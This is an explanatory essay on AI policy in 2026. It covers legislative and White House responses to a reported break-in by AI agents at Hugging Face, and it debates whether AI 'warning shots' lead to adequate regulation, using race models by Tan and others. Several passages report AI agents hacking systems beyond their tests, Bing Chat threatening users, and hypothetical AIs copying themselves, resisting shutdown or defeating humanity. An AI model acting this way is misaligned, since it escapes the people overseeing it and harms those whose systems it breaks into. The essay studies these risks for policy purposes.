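Not everyone who supported a proposal believed the warning. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, but still liked the idea of a select committee because its staff could learn about AI and the member's own staff would not have to.

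Congress could not pass much in September because the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the election. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and the warnings had evidently not alarmed the people who controlled the agenda that much. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but nothing broader on AI. On September 14 Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

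### The White House accord

Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX fifteen days after calling such efforts a conspiracy. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

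The title comes from an executive order Trump signed the same day, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the change. The new term makes the bills confusing to compare with the accord, because Sanders and Casar want to ban only superintelligence in the older sense of AI far more capable than people.

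The accord originally had no deadlines. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that an administration task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force agreed on dates with the companies in early December, and Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
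|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. But a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no audit a year later, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Congress also hasn't given any agency the power to fine a company that breaks the accord. The oil industry accepted a safety institute after Deepwater Horizon but put it inside its own lobbying group. Whether AI auditors do better will depend on who chooses them, what they are allowed to see and whether they can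 publish it.

### Laws that did not wait for an incident

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. The original proposal mostly regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and credit. Governments had begun discussing rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's popularity made those models a central issue in the negotiations. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and duties on the developers of such models took effect in August 2025. ChatGPT seems to have changed the contents of a bill that legislators were already considering, much as the elixir deaths of 1937 did with the American drug law.

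California passed its main AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. The law, a narrower successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it and dropped provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them.

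The July break-in was the first major test of SB 53, but the law did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the vetoed bill and SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

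Legislators who act before an accident have to guess what it will look like, and in this case they guessed wrong. The Kill Switch bill came after the break-in, but it may also have failed to address it. Waiting for an incident gives legislators information but does not ensure that they use it.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has the most complete enforcement arrangements. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration website on November 10, 2026 and announced a $55 million research centre, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state attorney general set up a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York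 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

All this happened within four months of the break-in, but the Act was already law and its deadline was approaching. The break-in did not create the duties, though it may have affected how much money and effort New York put into enforcing them.

### How long each response took

The delays are easiest to compare within the United States. The table counts only new duties on the companies that develop AI, so it leaves out rules for auditors and lawsuits under older laws.

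| Trigger | First formal proposal or order | First new duty in force |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 30, 2022 | Lieu's resolution, 57 days | Sharing of safety tests, about 14 months; revoked a year later |
| Restriction of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Executive order on voluntary vetting, about two months | None by early December 2026 |
| Disclosure of the break-in, July 21, 2026 | Kill Switch bill, 2 days | None by early December 2026 |
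| Coxon's warning, September 8, 2026 | Superintelligence ban bill, 15 days | None by early December 2026 |

The laws that did not depend on an incident were much slower to take effect, but they did impose duties. California's SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after Wiener introduced its vetoed predecessor in February 2024. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the first proposal.

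It is too early to conclude that the break-in failed to change the law. The Oil Pollution Act came almost seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and a federal AI law that took as long after the break-in would come in December 2027. It would also be hard to say what caused such a law, because the restriction of Mythos Preview, the break-in and Coxon's warning all happened within about five months, and there will probably be more incidents before Congress votes.

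The speed of the first proposal is a weak predictor of whether a law will follow. A member of Congress can introduce a bill without permission, and can introduce one that bans superintelligence as quickly as one that requires a form. The number of senators willing to vote for a bill, especially from the party that opposes it, would be a better predictor.

### Elections, jobs and electricity

Several other things were pushing politicians towards AI rules in 2026. The midterm elections were on November 3, eight weeks after Coxon's post and five weeks after the accord. An AP-NORC poll published on October 8 found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Politicians therefore had a reason to talk about AI safety even if they thought Coxon was wrong. The poll came after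 the break-in and the warnings, so by itself it cannot show whether they changed anyone's opinion.

The election also gave Democrats control of both chambers. In September, many of them had spoken of regulating AI in 2027 if they won. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which should help his bill more than another alarming post on X would. If a law passes in 2027, the change of majority will be at least as plausible a cause as the break-in.

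Many of the proposals and laws that followed the break-in had nothing to do with AI agents escaping control. Newsom signed several AI laws on September 30, but those described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) protect workers. Fear of losing jobs explains those laws better than the break-in does. The bill Johnson chose for the House floor in September was about data centres, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Counting every AI law passed after July 2026 as a response to the break-in would greatly exaggerate its effect.

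The effect of rising capability on policy is harder to separate from that of the incidents, because rising capability helped cause them. More capable agents are more likely to break into another company's systems, and they would worry officials even if they never did. The federal government had arranged to test new models in May and June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The September accord extended the same voluntary approach to companies' internal controls. It might well have happened without the break-in, perhaps later and with fewer promises.

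Long-term trends still do not easily explain Trump's change of tone between September 14 and September 29. Possible reasons include the approaching election and the companies' own requests for regulation. In late September, Nextgov also reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. It is hard to choose among these explanations without an account from someone who took part in the decision.

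The companies' requests may be a response to state laws. On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Reuters linked this to OpenAI's concern that AI could speed up its own development, and to the incidents with the company's agents. But a company facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois also has a commercial reason to want one national rule. Oil companies supported a federal spill law in the 1980s for the same reason. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Lieu asked the industry whether it would rather have federal rules or separate ones from 50 states.

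### China and Britain

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

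An incident channel is easy to agree on, as was the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl. But that treaty specified what a government must report and when, and neither leader has announced anything comparable for AI.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on November 30 for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first. This could delay a British law for a long time, because other governments have to agree to the principles.

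### What is law in December 2026

A developer of advanced AI in the United States must obey general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection, some federal rules on particular uses of AI, and the state laws. There is no general federal law on the safety of frontier models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | New duties on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Document models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks |
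| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Register, publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| California's auditor register | Signed; due by January 2029 | None; auditors must register |
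| Federal vetting before release | Voluntary | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| Kill Switch, FRONTIER and superintelligence ban bills | Not passed | None |

The three state laws on frontier models have similar provisions, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these provisions requires a company to get a licence before it trains or sells a model.

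A new federal law could weaken these rules. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would add federal oversight but, as introduced, bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill grew out of a draft from June, before the break-in.

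The same dispute over state laws held up oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez spill. Lieu has said he would reject an AI bill that stops states from going further than the federal government. On November 19, Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a summary of a version that would keep state laws that are more protective, but she had not released the text by the end of the month.

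## Arguments over whether AI warning shots would bring adequate policy

It is too early to know what law, if any, the break-in at Hugging Face will produce, but people who work on AI policy had already been arguing for years about what such incidents would lead to. Some expect a limited disaster to bring the adequate policy that reports and open letters have not. Others expect politicians to ignore it, misread it, or understand it and still race to develop AI.

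People often disagree about whether AI warning shots would bring adequate policy because they have different policies in mind. A rule that keeps AI agents off the internet during tests might be adequate if the worst outcome is more break-ins. Someone who thinks a far more capable AI could kill everyone would call the same rule a failure. Most people in this debate use the higher standard and ask whether a warning shot would lead governments to deal with the larger danger.

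### Why a warning shot might work

The idea that future AI systems could escape human control sounds strange, and a legislator who hears it has little to picture except films. An incident would give her a date, a company and a list of victims, and anyone with a proposal ready could use the policy window it opened.

Optimists often cite Three Mile Island, which changed both opinion and regulation without detectable harm to anyone's health. Earlier American reactor accidents had killed people but drawn much less attention, so the reaction to an accident does not depend only on its size. A film had just prepared the public for a story about a cover-up. When the plant's owner had to retract its reassurances, people who already distrusted the industry concluded that it was hiding something. Most people did not understand radiation, which made them more afraid. Films have also prepared the public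 for dangerous AI, many people distrust technology companies, and hardly anyone understands how AI systems work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop issuing licences after the Three Mile Island accident because Congress had already given it that power. No American agency has a general power to stop a company from training an AI model. Utilities had also nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1979, whereas AI companies are growing fast. The accident is therefore better evidence that an AI warning shot would get attention than that it would lead to strict rules.

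Accidents can also teach engineers how to prevent later ones, as air crashes do. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts this for aircraft and rockets but not for AI. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. AI developers train their models instead of designing each part, so when a model misbehaves, they usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. This is a serious limit, but developers can still learn from failures in how they run tests. OpenAI, for example, was able to cut off its agents' internet access without understanding their inner workings.

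### What an international agreement would need

Some writers on AI governance have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and proposed five conditions under which a shock is likely to produce an international agreement. AI meets few of them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a group of governments agreed in 2024 to form an international network of AI safety institutes. That network is still far from an agency that can bring rivals together and draft a treaty.

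| Condition | After Chernobyl | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | The IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | A network of national institutes |
| Clear attribution | Fallout traced to one reactor | Often depends on companies' own records |
| Harm across borders | Contamination in much of Europe | Likely for a large cyberattack, less so for other accidents |
| Aligned politics | Notification cost governments little | The US and China have begun a dialogue but still compete |
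| Ready solution | Guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Drafts by researchers |

The conditions come from a handful of cases, and some of those cases fit them poorly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, so clear attribution is not strictly necessary. COVID-19 spread worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. That agreement has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The conditions also do not predict whether an agreement will be strong or weak. Chernobyl met all five, but the treaties governments adopted in response that year set no safety standards for reactors.

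### How people could miss or misread a warning

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that calling an incident a "warning shot" requires an inference. People observe only that a system did something odd and that little harm followed. To call this a warning, they must also believe that a more capable system would do something similar with worse results, which is what sceptics doubt. Sceptics will call the behaviour a bug, and the developer will fix it.

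Gwern had in mind Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Some people took the threats as evidence that developers could not control their models, while others found them funny. Casper and colleagues criticize Microsoft for never publishing a report on the decisions that led to the behaviour, which would have helped outsiders judge the incident. A near miss can even be reassuring, because each failure that does no damage seems to show that such failures are harmless. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, for example, alarmed almost no one except a few engineers.

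People can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would count as a warning, such as an AI copying itself to an outside computer without permission, and checking later whether it has happened. In a forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it to about 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, but only to about 0.25 per cent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people, perhaps because they assumed that governments would respond strongly to so many deaths.

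Governments may also react to the wrong problem. Suppose an AI system that schedules freight trains overrides a speed limit to keep them on time, and forty people die. The railway at first blames a faulty signal, and the union blames staff cuts. The software company releases an update, a competitor offers a smarter system that would have detected the danger, and Parliament passes a law on signals. Each reaction may be sensible, but none deals with AI systems that pursue a target in ways nobody intended.

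If Anyone Builds It expects something similar if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, because AI companies could argue that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. Its main precedent is COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that possibility alone should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

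They also point out that the United States responded to September 11 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. By the same logic, the reaction to a minor disaster involving a weak AI could be misdirected and still go as far as a ban on superintelligence, if enough officials already wanted one.

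The hardest problem for relying on warning shots is that the worst AI disaster may not be preceded by smaller ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first and let people stop it. If so, minor incidents come from weaker systems and may reveal little about how a superintelligence would behave. Counting stuck valves can help estimate the risk of a nuclear meltdown because a stuck valve is one of the steps that lead to one. Nobody has shown that today's AI incidents are similarly steps toward a future catastrophe.

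On the other hand, AI abilities are very uneven. A model might be good enough at hacking to break out of a test but too poor at planning to get much further. Developers also replace models often, so a model with aims of its own might act early, before it is replaced. Both possibilities make visible failures more likely than they seemed when people imagined one system improving in secret. The July break-in is consistent with this, but it cannot show that the most dangerous system would also fail visibly.

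### When competition cancels the effect

Even if everyone understood a warning correctly, competition might prevent them from acting on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals, each deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. Each can deploy first and become the leader, or wait and become the follower.

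Let V be the value of AGI if it is safe, π the chance that it is safe, and D the loss that each rival suffers if it is not. Deployment costs I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading pays more than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

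V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

However terrible the disaster, its size has no effect on the decision. But a player who compared deploying with a world in which nobody deploys would demand a much higher value:

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, each player prefers to deploy first even though deployment brings an expected loss.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 100. Each player will deploy if AGI is worth more than 1.25, although the expected payoff from deployment is positive only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. If a warning shot then convinces both players that a disaster would cost 1,000, they will still deploy if AGI is worth more than 1.25, although the expected payoff is now positive only above 251.25.

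Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, and that it could even speed it up. A company that considers itself more careful than its rival has more reason to deploy first when a disaster looks worse. In Tan's example, if the company thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 79 per cent, a disaster cost of 100 is enough to lower its threshold for deploying from 1.25 to zero.

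These results depend on strong assumptions: the two players are similar, a disaster hurts both equally, and the winner takes nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the last of these in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting cannot prevent a disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which fear of destruction restrains a government because it can expect peace to continue if it does not strike first.

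A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that if one player holds back, the other does too and nobody deploys. With S = 0, the threshold becomes

V > [I + q(1 − π)D] / π.

| Chance that the rival also waits | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 per cent | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 100 per cent | 26.25 | 251.25 |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will wait makes the size of the disaster matter again. A warning shot might also raise that chance, because each rival knows that the other has seen it.

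Tan's threshold also depends on π, the probability that AGI is safe. If an accident lowers both players' estimate of π from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. Tan treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but an accident usually provides more evidence about how likely a disaster is.

One of Tan's proposed remedies is a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be collected in advance, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan calculates that a liability of twice D would make each player wait as long as is best for both players, but concedes that no company or government could post that much. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

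Sharing the prize would also reduce the reward for being first, but in the numerical example, giving the follower a quarter of it raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. The follower would need about 49 per cent for the threshold to reach the level that is best for both players together.

Of the remedies, verification most directly makes the size of the disaster matter again. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from deploying, the leader has time to wait until AGI is worth the risk. But inspections might also reveal that one side is about to win, and the other might then rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

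### Models in which fear does restrain the race

Roussel and colleagues also model two rivals, in this case states, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, and win safely, so pausing reduces the chance of disaster. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time.

If a safe win is worth 1 to a state, their formulas give two thresholds for the loss from a catastrophe. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a state should pause if its rival pauses and the loss exceeds about 1.6. It should pause even if its rival races when the loss exceeds about 8.9. Between these thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. A warning shot that raised the perceived loss from 1 to 3 would therefore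 make a joint pause possible but would not guarantee it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to Tan's assumptions, because in its model a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. But the firms can change speed at any time, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety research, so that firm can reduce the risk by pausing. When the risk is low, the firms race forever. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and when it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

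Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced and by 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant, both keeping pace with safety research is more profitable than racing if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent. A credible warning could raise the firms' estimates of the risk above that level. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

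Real people may be less restrained than these calculations suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely. Unsafe development earned a player 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the other player did. But once the accumulated risk passed about 13 per cent, players could expect to earn more if both chose safety throughout than if neither did. Each player alone bore the risk of their own choices, so they had more reason to be careful than a company whose rivals share the harm from its mistakes.

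In these models, competition cancels the effect of a warning only if holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. For the United States and China, whether holding back would reduce the danger depends on how each expects the other to respond, and a warning shot could change those expectations. None of the models can predict how AI companies or governments will behave.

### Whether concern needs a disaster

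Some people think a disaster is unnecessary because concern about AI has grown as evidence accumulates. Governments set up safety institutes after expert warnings in 2023, without a disaster. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing the development of AI capabilities in September 2026, and other American AI leaders soon supported him. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

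They also argue that AI, unlike most hazards, threatens politicians themselves. An oil spill can ruin a coast without endangering ministers, but human extinction would kill them too. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, so on this view governments could also understand the danger of AI before a disaster.

The nuclear comparison is awkward because governments that understood the bomb's power hurried to build it, largely for fear that an enemy would get it first. The September appeals also came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so they are not clear evidence that concern grows without incidents.

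Roussel and colleagues cite some evidence from before the break-in. In 2023 polls, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause in development. The researchers also cite President Biden's short-lived 2023 executive order as a sign that governments were taking the risk more seriously. This evidence shows that concern had spread, but not that it was strong enough to bring lasting rules. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

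### Drafts, reports and thresholds prepared in advance

People who disagree about warning shots often recommend the same preparations, such as writing the policy now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft that governments could adopt once they have the political will. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so the draft relies on the United States and China to persuade or press other countries to join.

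A draft agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries shut down a dangerous AI system and recognise the incident as a warning. The American and Chinese governments both want to slow down, but each fears that the other will continue, so they need inspections before they can limit the size of training runs. Developing those inspections may take longer than governments remain willing to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) therefore recommends preparing verification tools early, along with ways to pause particular research in data centres.

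Governments can also agree in advance on what would trigger a response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes policies in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for, the level of each that would cause concern, and the safeguards it will add at that level. A voluntary Chinese framework from July 2025 uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain would cross a red line, which could lead to limits on its development or release.

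Such thresholds partly address Gwern's objection, because people decide what counts as a warning before they know whose product will trigger it. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also define at least one risk level that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass the highest level, which gives regulators time to prepare.

But whether a threshold holds depends on who enforces it. Under California's SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, so a company can set a high threshold or revise its threshold when a competitor catches up. Thresholds set by a regulator would be harder to change for convenience, but also harder to correct if the tests turned out to measure the wrong thing.

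Incident reports could reveal warnings that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. The European code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines help only if the definition of a reportable incident covers the event, which California's did not in July. Someone also has to pick out the important reports, which the American nuclear regulator failed to do before Three Mile Island.

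### Evidence-seeking policy and its critics

Casper and colleagues think governments should stop treating a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a required nutrition label is the second. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to quickly require registration, risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence.

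They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and records of how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. New York and California have since required some of the others.

Documentation would also change companies' incentives. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. If every developer had to keep records and courts could compare them, a company that had done less than its competitors would look worse. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but argue that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

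Some critics want strong evidence before governments adopt strict AI rules. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in 2024 that policies which commit a government heavily should be based on risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton say that estimates of the probability of an AGI catastrophe mean little because there are no past data to check them against.

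There is a good case for this caution. Legislators who act early may aim at the wrong danger, as California's did with SB 53. A rule based on training cost can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train and burden a harmless one that was expensive. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than new competitors, so a mistaken rule may protect the firms it was supposed to restrain. A rule also becomes hard to repeal once an agency and an auditing industry depend on it.

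Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to examine the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument. Their better reply is that companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. If a government demands proof without requiring companies to disclose their evidence, it lets the industry decide when the proof exists, as tobacco companies tried to do.

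The two sides disagree less about reporting than about licences, limits on training and pauses. Bommasani and colleagues also favour a registry and incident reporting, though they do not say what regulators should do about either. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calibrate an estimate of extinction risk, but a government that waits for the data to do so will never act in time, because the data would consist of extinctions. It could instead act on measured steps towards the danger, such as an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Evidence-seeking rules can reveal those steps but do not settle how much evidence should trigger a halt, a question that thresholds agreed in advance could settle.

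### False alarms and hoping for disasters

Any system sensitive enough to catch a rare danger will raise many false alarms. Suppose regulators test 1,000 AI models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test flags 18 of the dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so about 84 per cent of the alarms are false. Yet a flagged model has about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 2 per cent before the test, which may well justify a delay and further tests.

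People who hear only that an alarm was raised and that nothing happened may learn to ignore alarms. Astronomers faced the same problem with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Regulators can reduce the damage by saying beforehand how many alarms they expect to be false, and by making the first response cheap and reversible. Warnings that name a date are especially risky for the people who give them. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 mentioned the end of the decade. If nothing terrible has happened by then, sceptics will cite it against later warnings, even though the danger may still be real.

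However, advocates who try to avoid false alarms by keeping quiet until an event is unmistakable may speak too late. And if they publish every worrying test result separately, people may get used to them one at a time. One suggestion is for government institutes to combine test results in a prominent report twice a year, which would make gradual changes easier to notice. Urgent findings would still need separate warnings.

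Some campaigners have said openly that they hope for a warning shot. Others find this callous, because it means hoping for the kind of harm they are supposed to be preventing. It is also bad strategy, because a campaigner who expects a disaster to persuade everyone may neglect the slow work of explaining the danger, and without that work people may not recognise the disaster as a warning. Opponents will also find it easier to dismiss her interpretation of an accident if she had been wishing for one. She can draft a bill and find sponsors without wanting anyone to get hurt, and the bill may pass after an election rather than a disaster.
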